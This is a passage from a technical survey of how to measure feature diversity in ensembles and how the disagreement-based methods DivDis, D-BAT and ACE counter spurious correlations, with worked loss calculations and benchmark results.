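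A value of 1 means both models get the same inputs wrong, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. With the animal as the correct label and all four kinds of photograph equally common, *c* with *s* scores 0 and "and" with "or" scores −0.33. By this measure, the ensemble without the intended rule is more diverse, because its two members misclassify different photographs.

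Measures of this kind need only the models' outputs, so they work across architectures and for commercial models whose weights are secret. But they cover only the inputs someone chose to test. On the training photographs in the running example, all four rules look identical by every such measure.

### Measuring which features a model uses

The most direct test of which features a model uses randomises every property of the input except one, as the test sets for the four-block collages do. The two percentage columns in the table of four rules show the results of such a test. They distinguish *c* from *s* but not "and" from "or", which have the same scores even though their outputs differ on every conflict input. Such a test can therefore miss differences in how a model combines features.

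*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a definition. A model is invariant to a property if setting that property at random does not raise the model's loss. Two models are "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same properties. By this definition, *c* and *s* are dissimilar, while "and" and "or" are similar because neither is invariant to anything. The definition ignores how much a model relies on each property, so a model that relies almost entirely on the animal counts as similar to one that relies almost entirely on the background, as long as each makes some use of both.

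One of their experiments shows how much such tests can reveal beyond ordinary accuracy. They placed a small box in CIFAR-10 images so that its position indicated the class. They trained a network on data in which 60% of images had the box, then continued training on 2,500 images without it. One version used ordinary training, and the other used a method that pushes the weights away from the original solution and makes the network's internal representations similar with and without the box. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

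| Test images | Ordinary further training | Training away from the original solution |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

On images without the box, the two networks score within two points of each other. Only the tests that manipulate the box show that one network still relies on it and the other does not. These tests require knowing the cue and being able to edit it, which is hard for cues such as staining differences between hospitals.

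If the cue is known but can't be edited, researchers can correlate a model's outputs with labels for it. Across the four kinds of photograph, the output of "follow *c*" has a correlation of 1 with the animal and 0 with the background. The outputs of "and" and "or" have a correlation of about 0.58 with each. This approach fails wherever the properties are correlated with each other, and when they are completely correlated, the outputs of all four rules have a correlation of 1 with both. It also can't test for a cue that nobody has labelled.

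Input gradients do not require a list of cues. The gradient ∇*f*(**x**) records how strongly a model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input **x**. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad compare two models by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 0 if the gradients are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. If small random noise is added to **x**, the mutual information between the two outputs is approximately

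−½ ln(1 − cos²(∇*f*₁(**x**), ∇*f*₂(**x**))),

so perpendicular gradients mean that the outputs vary independently near **x**.

Suppose the models in the running example compute scores and output 1 when the score is positive. A natural score for "and" is *c* + *s* − 1.5, and for "or" it is *c* + *s* − 0.5. Both scores respond equally to *c* and *s*, so the squared cosine is 1, which correctly indicates that the two rules use the same features. For the rules *c* and *s*, it is 0. But these results depend on making small changes to the input. If we instead flip one property completely and look at the output, no single flip changes both "and" and "or", whichever of the four photographs we start from. By that local test, the two rules seem to use separate features. Gradients can also differ only in directions in which natural images never vary, so two models with perpendicular gradients may behave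 identically in practice.

Attribution maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, highlight the regions of an image that most affected an output. They work well when the intended feature and the spurious cue are in different places, as with a bird and its background. They are less useful when both belong to the same object, because a map that highlights a ball cannot show whether the model responded to its colour, size or shape.

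Lubana and colleagues also suggest using weights to test whether two networks use different features. They looked for paths through weight space between trained networks along which the loss stays low. A curved low-loss path could connect networks that relied on the box to networks that relied on the photograph, but a straight one could not. They conjecture that two networks use different features if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after their neurons are reordered. A straight low-loss path does not show that two networks use the same features, because one can also exist between networks that use different features of similar complexity.

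### What studies of prediction diversity found

Fort and colleagues investigated why independent ensembles work so well. They trained image classifiers from different seeds and found that the weights were nearly perpendicular and the predictions clearly different. They also made variants of a single trained network in four ways, such as moving its weights in random directions or switching off random neurons. Some variants were far from the original in weight space but made similar predictions. At a given accuracy, new seeds produced more disagreement than any of the four methods. This explains why combining seeds helps on ordinary images, but Fort and colleagues compared only predictions, and two networks can misclassify different photographs even if both rely on texture.

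Models' predictions differ more when their training differs more. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers, mostly with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%, and measured the share of images that exactly one model of a pair classified correctly. This share was smallest for pairs that differed only in the seed. It was progressively larger for pairs that differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and training data, in that order. Combining a standard network (76.5% accuracy) with ALIGN (75.5%), which learned from images paired with text, raised accuracy to 83.4%.

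To test whether the features also differed, they joined the internal representations of two models, ranked the dimensions by how little they overlapped, and counted how many a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. The classifier needed 2,304 dimensions on average for pairs that differed only in the seed, and 512 for pairs that differed in training data. This suggests the models had learned complementary information, although the count could also fall because one model's representation is more compact. The count does not identify the features, and a model may not use everything in its representation to make predictions.

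Since then, studies of language models have found less variety than the number of developers might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one benchmark, random choices would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed considerably more often, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key would contribute to this, since good models would all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

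*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The result was nearly the same without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data. Shared errors do not prove that the models use the same features, because a surprising event can lead forecasters to the same error even if they relied on quite different evidence. But they do show that using models from several companies does not guarantee diverse predictions.

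One way to make models differ is to reward diversity in their predictions during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this with 574 ensembles and four ways of encouraging or discouraging diversity. Encouraging it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%. Discouraging diversity in large networks usually did no harm.

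Abe and colleagues explain the difference by decomposing the loss of an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities. This loss equals the members' average loss minus a term that grows with their diversity, so more diversity helps only if it raises that term by more than it raises the average loss. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, and we make them differ by lowering one probability to 0.6. The diversity term rises from 0 to about 0.03, but the members' average loss rises by about 0.25. Large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so most of the added diversity is harmful in this way. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the penalty had increased diversity the most. Large networks that predict unbounded quantities instead of classes could benefit from diversity.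 This fits the explanation, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

These results concern averaged predictions, and Abe and colleagues did not study diversity in features, so the results do not rule out that a penalty could produce one good member to choose. But in the running example, a penalty computed on the training photographs could not do that. The rules *c* and *s* give the same correct outputs there, so replacing one with the other does not increase the diversity of the predictions. A member can increase it only by becoming less accurate or less confident. To reward a switch from the background to the animal, the penalty has to use inputs on which the two rules differ, or compare the features themselves.

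## Training models to disagree on unlabelled inputs

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE get the missing photographs, such as a cow on sand, from a second, unlabelled collection, which a developer might gather where the model will be used. All three methods fit every member of the ensemble to the labelled photographs and add a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement on the unlabelled ones. If one member classifies by background, another can fit the training labels and still disagree on the cow on sand by classifying by animal.

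The methods define disagreement differently, and they apply it to different shares of the unlabelled images.

### Independent predictions

DivDis trains one network with several output heads, which share every layer except the last. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most experiments. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It draws a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled images and runs both through the network.
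2. On the labelled batch, it computes each head's cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label.
3. On the unlabelled batch, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of heads.
4. It compares each head's average prediction on the unlabelled batch with a class distribution *p*(*y*) that the developer has chosen.
5. It adds these terms and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total.

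The total loss is

Σᵢ CE(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*f*ᵢ; *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(*p*(*ŷ*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*y*)),

where CE is cross-entropy, *I* is mutual information, KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two extra terms. Because each step processes two batches, it costs about twice as much as a step of standard training.

To estimate mutual information, the program multiplies the two heads' probabilities for each image, averages the products over the batch, and compares the result with what independent heads would produce. With only one image, the two always match, so the estimate is zero. If the batch has two images, and both heads give "camel" a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, the mutual information is about 0.32 bits. Training can lower it by making one head's answers vary independently of the other's.

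The last term in the loss penalises heads that output the same class for every unlabelled image. Such a head has no mutual information with any other head, and it could still fit the training labels if it treated the unlabelled images differently from the training images. The term pulls each head's average prediction towards *p*(*y*), which can be the share of each class in the training labels.

In the running example, the term also makes it easier to tell the useful pair of rules from the useless one. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, *c* and *s* each output "camel" half the time, as in training, so they incur no penalty. The rule "*c* and *s*" outputs "camel" only a quarter of the time, which incurs a penalty of 0.19 bits, and the penalty for "*c* or *s*" is the same. If the unlabelled inputs are all conflict inputs, mutual information is 1 bit lower for "and" with "or"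 than for *c* with *s*. But the outputs of "and" and "or" are then constant, so each rule incurs a penalty of 1 bit. With mutual information and the penalty weighted equally, the right pair, *c* with *s*, has the lower total, at 1 bit compared with 2 bits for "and" with "or".

In a small experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads on points in a plane. The labelled points filled two opposite quadrants, so either coordinate predicted the label, and the unlabelled points filled all four. For about the first hundred steps, both heads learned nearly the same boundary as standard training. Their mutual information then fell, and one head came to use the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. The heads still separated this way when noise made the intended coordinate a slightly less accurate predictor than the other. In a version with three coordinates, independently trained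 models all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads relied on different coordinates.

### Contradicting the first model

D-BAT trains separate models one after another. The first gets standard training, so it usually follows the dominant cue. D-BAT then freezes that model and trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images.

Pagliardini and colleagues derive this from a worst-case argument. Suppose that at least one of the rules in *T*, the set of rules that fit the training data best, is also correct on the new images. The first model's error on those images is the rate at which it disagrees with that correct rule. Nobody knows which rule is correct, but the error cannot be higher than the first model's rate of disagreement with the rule in *T* that disagrees with it most, and D-BAT trains the second model to be that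 rule.

If the first model follows the background (*s*), it disagrees with "follow *c*" on every conflict input and with "and" and "or" on half of them, so the search leads to "follow *c*". If the first model follows the animal (*c*), the same search leads to "follow *s*". The second model is therefore not necessarily better, and someone still has to choose between the two.

For two classes, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to class 1 on an unlabelled image. The agreement loss is

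*A* = −ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each sampled a class from its predicted probabilities. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the probability of disagreement is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the loss is 1.71. If the second model gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 instead, the probability of disagreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.20. The second model's full objective is its average loss on the labelled images plus α times the agreement loss on the unlabelled images.

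| First model's probability | Loss if the second gives 0.9 | Loss if the second gives 0.5 | Loss if the second gives 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The bottom row shows that when the first model is undecided, the loss is the same whatever the second model predicts, so training does not push the second model to differ. D-BAT therefore works best when the first model confidently follows one cue.

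Pagliardini and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that the method finds the other feature in an idealised case. They assume that *c*, *s* and the label always match in training, that the first model follows *s* with complete certainty, and that the unlabelled data consist only of the combinations missing from training, in equal numbers. The second model that minimises the D-BAT objective then follows only *c*.

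The training labels fix the second model's output for a cow on grass and a camel on sand. The first model classifies a cow on sand as a camel and a camel on grass as a cow, so the agreement loss is lowest when the second model gives the opposite answer to both. With these outputs, the second model follows *c* on all four inputs.

The theorem requires the unlabelled data to contain new combinations of the features, since otherwise the second model could disagree only by contradicting the training labels. The theorem also leaves out everything else in an image. If the new images showed signs of a different camera, for example, the second model could use those signs to recognise them and reverse its answers, like the "adversary" described earlier. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce different features when telling the training data from the unlabelled data is easier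 than learning a new feature. Daniels and colleagues report the same limitation for ACE.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once. This sometimes worked, but training was less stable, and in their two-dimensional example both models learned more complicated boundaries than necessary. The researchers prefer to keep the simplest model because nobody knows in advance whether the simple cue is spurious.

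For tasks with more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one model predicts and treats all the others as a single alternative. For ensembles of more than two models, it penalises each new model for its average agreement with all earlier ones. This is a problem with two classes, because a third model cannot disagree with both of two models that already disagree with each other. If those two give one class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on an image, the third model's average loss is 0.96 when it matches either of them and 0.69 when it gives 0.5, so the loss favours an undecided prediction on that image. DivDis does not have this problem, since several yes-or-no predictions can all be independent of one another.

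D-BAT's simpler loss has the advantage that it can be computed for each image separately, whereas estimating mutual information takes a large batch. Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that minimising mutual information can select the wrong second model. They repeated the two-dimensional experiment but drew unlabelled points only from the two quadrants missing from training. If the first model uses one coordinate, a second model that uses the other gives the opposite answer on every unlabelled point, so their mutual information is as high as possible. A diagonal boundary that mixes both coordinates cuts each of these quadrants in half. Its answers are independent of the first model's, so minimising mutual information selects the diagonal. The term that balances the classes would not prevent this, because the diagonal assigns half the points to each class.

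This objection does not apply to Lee and colleagues' own version, where the unlabelled points covered all four quadrants and the two coordinates were independent. Each loss suits a different mixture of inputs, and Benoit and colleagues found that what each method learns depends heavily on the mix rate.

### Disagreement on selected images

ACE trains the members to disagree on only a share of the unlabelled images, which the developer sets as a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 10%. In Daniels and colleagues' experiments, it trained two heads on a shared network. At each training step, ACE ranks the unlabelled images by how likely the heads are to disagree on them, given their current probabilities, and selects the top share. For each selected image, it then takes the most likely pair of differing labels and trains each head towards its label in that pair, as if both labels were correct.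 The remaining unlabelled images add nothing to the loss.

For a selected image on which the first head leans towards class 1 and the second towards class 0, the loss is

−ln *p*₁ − ln(1 − *p*₂).

Suppose the unlabelled batch has one photograph of each kind and the lower bound is 25%, so the program selects one image. The first head has begun to use the animal, and the second has begun to use the background.

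| Photograph | First head's probability of "camel" | Second head's probability of "camel" | D-BAT's agreement loss | ACE's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Cow on sand | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |

D-BAT gives its largest penalties to the cow on grass and the camel on sand, where both heads are right and should agree. ACE leaves these two out and strengthens a difference between the heads that has already begun to appear on the camel on grass. If the lower bound were 50%, ACE would also select the cow on sand and push the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel".

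ACE can also reinforce a bad start, because the heads set their own targets. If they first disagree because of blur or an unusual camera angle, training will strengthen that difference instead. In the experiments, the bound started at zero and rose steadily after each pass through the data, so only the clearest disagreements counted early on. This gradual increase improved results substantially when conflict inputs were rare and the final bound was 50%, but it helped only a little with a final bound of 10%.

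Daniels and colleagues also had to choose between requiring a minimum number of images in each direction of disagreement and setting one minimum for both directions together. Separate minimums worked better on balanced datasets, and a joint minimum worked better when one direction was much more common. In the version of CelebA they used, for example, dark-haired women far outnumber blond men among the conflict images.

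### Results when the correlation is complete

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with three other ensembles on Waterbirds-CC, the version of the bird dataset whose training set has no conflict inputs. Each ensemble had two members.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | 34.8% |
| Independent ensemble, with the better member selected | 36.0% |
| Gradient-based method of Teney and colleagues, as reimplemented by Lee and colleagues | 33.4% |
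| DivDis | 82.4% |

Selecting the better member raised the independent ensemble's score by only about one point, so both members performed poorly. All three competing scores are below the 50% that guessing would give. We would expect this from models that rely on the background, since they systematically misclassify landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

The comparison shows that the first stage matters, but DivDis also had more information. It alone trained on unlabelled images in which half the birds were on the mismatched background. The comparison also used only two members, whereas Teney and colleagues used up to 96. The table therefore does not show how the two kinds of penalty would compare with the same images and as many members as each needed.

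DivDis also did well on most of the other completely correlated tasks. In one of these, MultiNLI-CC, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" and "nothing" appear in every contradiction and nowhere else.

| Task (intended feature / spurious cue) | Standard training | DivDis without the class-balancing term | DivDis |
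|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird / background) | 7.0% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC (open mouth / lipstick) | 57.0% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC (attractive / smiling) | 41.1% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC (heavy make-up / big lips) | 23.0% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC (contradiction / negation words) | 22.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% |

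These figures are worst-group accuracies. The class-balancing term helped in four of the six tasks and made almost no difference in the other two, so most of the improvement comes from the mutual-information term. Standard training did better than DivDis on wavy hair. Its 71.9% accuracy there suggests that the network already relied heavily on the hair, which left DivDis with less reliance on the spurious cue to correct.

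Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three datasets with complete correlation, using unlabelled images from the same distribution as the test images. In coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in the training set, but the colours are random in the test set. The other two datasets are the digit-and-clothing and digit-and-vehicle pairs.

| Dataset | Standard training | D-BAT, better of two models |
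|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% |

The standard networks did little better than guessing, which would give 10% on coloured MNIST and 50% on the other two. The D-BAT scores are for whichever model did better on labelled validation images, in which the easy cue was also random. Without such images, a user could not be sure of picking the right model.

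DivDis reached just over 75% on MNIST-CIFAR. Grad-CAM maps of one training image showed one head responding to the digit and the other to the vehicle, although both predicted the same class. DivDis and D-BAT both clearly used more than the digit, but neither came close to the 95.4% that Shah and colleagues' larger network reached when trained on the vehicles alone. D-BAT's small network for this task may explain part of the gap. The vehicle is also harder to learn than clothing, which is consistent with D-BAT's lower score on it.

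The four-block collages test whether disagreement can uncover more than two features. Lee and colleagues gave DivDis unlabelled collages in which the four blocks varied independently, and they reported the best head for each test set.

| Informative block | Trained on that block alone | DivDis, two heads | DivDis, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| SVHN house number | 89.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% |
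| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 vehicle | 68.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The best of 32 independently trained networks had stayed near 50% on every block except the digit, so four heads are a clear improvement. But the heads score lower on harder blocks, and barely above chance on the vehicle. Training them to disagree made them use other cues, but they still favoured easier ones. That is a problem if the intended feature is the hardest of several to learn.

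### Results without a planted cue

In real data, the spurious cue may be unknown and may not correlate completely with the label. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from several hospitals, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%. DivDis reached 90.4%, while the best of five other methods that also use unlabelled data reached 86.7%. The DivDis and D-BAT scores are not directly comparable, because D-BAT trained on unlabelled images from the test hospital, while DivDis used the benchmark's unlabelled validation images.

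These are large gains on a realistic task, but they don't show that the models found the intended feature. Without an annotated cue, we can't check whether the first D-BAT model relied on staining and the second did not. The best value of α was also tiny, at one millionth. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that large networks can easily find artificial ways to disagree. They add that when the new images resemble the training images and the first model already does well on them, strong pressure to disagree would force the second model into mistakes.

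D-BAT barely improved accuracy on Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.1% for the better single model, a difference within the variation between runs, and from 52.0% to 52.7% for the two models combined. The change of style may make every feature harder to recognise instead of making one dominant cue misleading. If so, training a second model to avoid the features the first one uses would help little.

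Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on the chest X-rays in which a drain is the spurious cue. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. For patients with a drain, the AUC was 0.904 after standard training and 0.902 with DivDis. For patients without a drain, it rose from 0.717 to 0.737. The gap between the two groups narrowed, as intended, but most of it remained. The researchers had also chosen the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about the drain in advance.

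Yunis objects that all such methods need a sample from the test distribution, which developers may not know beforehand. One response is to make that sample artificially. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images at random, trains all heads to classify the clear images correctly, and encourages them to disagree on the blurred ones. Its purpose is to detect unfamiliar satellite and aerial images. Blurring could not produce an image of a cow on sand, so it would not separate the animal from the background.

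### When some training images break the correlation

In the ordinary version of Waterbirds, 5% of training images have a mismatched background, so the bird predicts the labels better than the background does. These images also make it harder to train members to disagree. A member that relies on the background no longer fits all the labels, so training pushes both members towards using the bird.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on this dataset. They recorded how well the ensemble classified both the bird and the background, which shows whether it had learned both features. The number after ACE is the lower bound on the mix rate.

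| Method | Bird accuracy, average | Background accuracy, average | Bird accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and ACE 0.5 classified birds about equally well, but ACE 0.5 was nearly 18 points better at classifying the background, so its two heads came much closer to representing one feature each. A bound of 0.5 suits Waterbirds, where about half of the unlabelled images are conflict inputs. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did much worse on the worst group.

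D-BAT did worse than standard training, and its average accuracy varied by about 19 points between runs. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to the first model's lack of a clear preference. Standard training on these labels produced a network whose answers matched the bird on 84.7% of test images and the background on 63.1%, so it used both. Training a second model to disagree with that mixture does not isolate a single feature, and it pushes the second model to get the bird wrong where the first got it right.

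A further experiment by Daniels and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained one member on background labels and the other on bird labels, while still pushing them to disagree on the unlabelled images. D-BAT's average accuracy rose to 89.6% on birds and 91.8% on backgrounds, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 50.3%. ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6%. But labelling the background in every training image requires someone to identify the spurious cue first, which these methods are meant to make unnecessary.

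The training set-up probably also contributed to D-BAT's poor result. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported an overall accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for standard training. They trained for 300 passes through the data and used labelled validation images to choose a weight of 0.0001 for the disagreement term. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15 and split five passes between D-BAT's two models, which have to be trained in turn. They chose the weight without labels from the new distribution, which is closer to the situation the methods are designed for, but the much larger weight and much shorter training could both have hurt accuracy. The 60.2% is therefore better evidence that D-BAT is sensitive to its training settings than that it cannot work on this dataset.

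DivDis results also differ between papers. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on ordinary Waterbirds when they tuned λ₁ and λ₂ for that measure, and 81.0% when they tuned for average accuracy. Both are well above the 67.7% that Daniels and colleagues obtained. On CelebA's hair-colour task, DivDis reached only 55.0% with either kind of tuning. JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the images a first model got wrong, reached 81.1% on the same task when its developers could tune for the worst group and 40.6% when they could not.

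Researchers dispute how to tune the strength of disagreement without labels from the new setting. Lee and colleagues tried a grid of values for λ₁ and λ₂ on ordinary Waterbirds and found that settings with high accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution also had high worst-group accuracy. They conclude that labelled source data are enough for tuning. Daniels and colleagues reply that this should fail under complete correlation, because a model that follows the spurious cue gets a perfect score on held-out source data. In their experiments with completely correlated datasets, DivDis's loss on those data had almost no relationship with its test performance. The two findings are compatible, because the cue and the label conflict in 5% of ordinary Waterbirds inputs, which gives held-out accuracy some information about which feature a model uses. Complete correlation removes that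 information.

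## How the choice of unlabelled inputs decides what is found

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE learn about the new setting only from the unlabelled inputs, so those inputs largely determine which rules the members learn. Researchers have mostly studied the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs that are conflict inputs, such as cows on sand. Benoit and colleagues instead report the spurious ratio, which is one minus the mix rate.

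### Each loss suits a different mix rate

The disagreement loss should be as low as possible when the ensemble has the pair of rules the developer wants, with one member following the animal and the other the background. Otherwise, training can lower the loss by moving away from this pair. Daniels and colleagues prove when each method meets this condition. Mutual information is zero only if the two outputs are independent, which with balanced classes requires a mix rate of exactly 50%. D-BAT's agreement loss is zero only if the members disagree on every input, which requires a mix rate of 100%. ACE's loss can be zero at any mix rate at or above the bound the developer sets.

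The table shows the value of each loss for the right pair when both animals and both backgrounds are equally common. Mutual information is in bits and is calculated as if the outputs were certain. For D-BAT and ACE, each member gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and ACE's figure is the average per selected image. The units differ, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Mix rate | DivDis (mutual information) | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
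|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 3.53 | 0.02 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 2.95 | 0.02 | 2.32 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A minimal loss does not guarantee success. Daniels and colleagues point out that every pair that fits the labels minimises the ordinary training loss, including the right one.

The best mix rate for DivDis changes if the classes are unbalanced. If one member outputs class 1 on a share *p* of the unlabelled inputs and the other on a share *q*, independent outputs disagree at a rate of

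*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

In Daniels and colleagues' version of CelebA, where hair colour is the intended feature and gender the spurious cue, 98% of the conflict images show dark-haired women. If the unlabelled set contained only conflict images, a member that follows hair would output "dark" for 98% of them, and a member that follows gender would output "blond" for the same 98%. This pair would disagree on every image, but independent outputs with the same frequencies would already disagree on 96%. The pair's mutual information is therefore only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit if half the images showed dark-haired women. DivDis's class-balancing term could still penalise both members for predicting one class so often.

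### What replaces the right rule

Benoit and colleagues worked out which rules the losses lead to in a simple task. The inputs are points in a square, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ between −1 and 1. The labelled points lie in the upper left quarter (class 0) and the lower right quarter (class 1). The intended rule outputs class 1 when *x*₁ is positive, so its boundary is vertical. The spurious rule outputs class 1 when *x*₂ is negative, so its boundary is horizontal. The two rules agree on all labelled points and conflict in the other two quarters.

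Benoit and colleagues consider only straight boundaries through the centre and assume that the first model has learned the spurious rule. To compare only the losses, they use DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does. Their Proposition 1 covers two mix rates.

At a mix rate of 100%, all unlabelled points lie in the two conflict quarters. D-BAT's loss is lowest if the second model disagrees with the first on all of them. The intended rule does this, and so does the spurious rule with its classes swapped, but the swapped rule gets every training label wrong, so D-BAT finds the intended rule. DivDis-Seq finds the diagonal, as in the similar experiment by Pagliardini and colleagues, because it is the only straight boundary that fits the labels, agrees with the first model on half of the unlabelled points and puts half of them in each class.

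At a mix rate of 50%, the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly. The intended rule agrees with the spurious rule on exactly half of them, so DivDis-Seq finds it. D-BAT still penalises every agreement, including in the quarters where both rules are right. It therefore returns the inverse of the spurious rule, which is the only rule that contradicts the first model everywhere.

Between these two cases, the boundary that DivDis-Seq finds turns gradually. At a mix rate *m* between 0.5 and 1, it is tilted away from the intended boundary by an angle θ with

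tan θ = 2 − 1/*m*.

The accuracies below are for test points spread evenly over the square.

| Mix rate | D-BAT's second model | Accuracy | DivDis-Seq's second model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Intended rule | 100% | Diagonal, tilted by 45° | 75% |
| 75% | Between the intended rule and the inverted spurious rule, in experiments | 50–100% | Boundary tilted by 34° | 83% |
| 50% | Spurious rule, inverted | 50% | Intended rule | 100% |

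The diagonal and the inverted rule fail in different ways. The diagonal blends both coordinates and reaches the same 75% as "*c* and *s*" in the running example. The inverted rule uses only the spurious coordinate, so D-BAT's two models disagree everywhere even though both rely on the same feature.

D-BAT's half of the proof makes the strong assumption that the models' outputs are certain, so the agreement loss is infinite wherever the models agree. The ordinary training loss is also infinite for a wrong answer given with certainty, so the result depends on which term counts for more. Benoit and colleagues say that with less certain outputs the inversion still occurs if α, the weight of the agreement loss, is large enough. They confirmed this by training linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. A small neural network gave similar results, and with D-BAT it misclassified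 training points at mix rates of 75% and 50%. They offer no proof for the original DivDis, which trains both heads at once. In their experiments, it found both rules at a mix rate of 50% and missed the intended one at 100%.

ACE also discourages blended rules by training the heads to give confident answers on the selected inputs, which pushes the boundaries into gaps where there are few points. In Daniels and colleagues' version of the two-dimensional task, the points form a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter, so a diagonal boundary would cut through two clusters, while the vertical and horizontal boundaries pass between them. This effect depends on the gaps, which would not exist if the points filled the square evenly. Daniels and colleagues assume that the concepts people care about usually have such gaps between their categories.

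### Results on images and text

Benoit and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for images, using the MNIST-CIFAR pairs. They varied the mix rate by changing how digits and vehicles were paired in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100%, and DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at 50%. A method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from its best mix rate. The accuracy of all three methods fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero, because the unlabelled images no longer contained anything to separate the digit from the vehicle. The pairs of digits and clothing gave similar results.

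The pattern stayed the same even when Benoit and colleagues chose the best α separately for each mix rate, using labelled images in which the digit was random. Training more models did not help either. They suggest estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate, but they did not test either idea.

The effect was much smaller on a hair-colour version of CelebA-CC.

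| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

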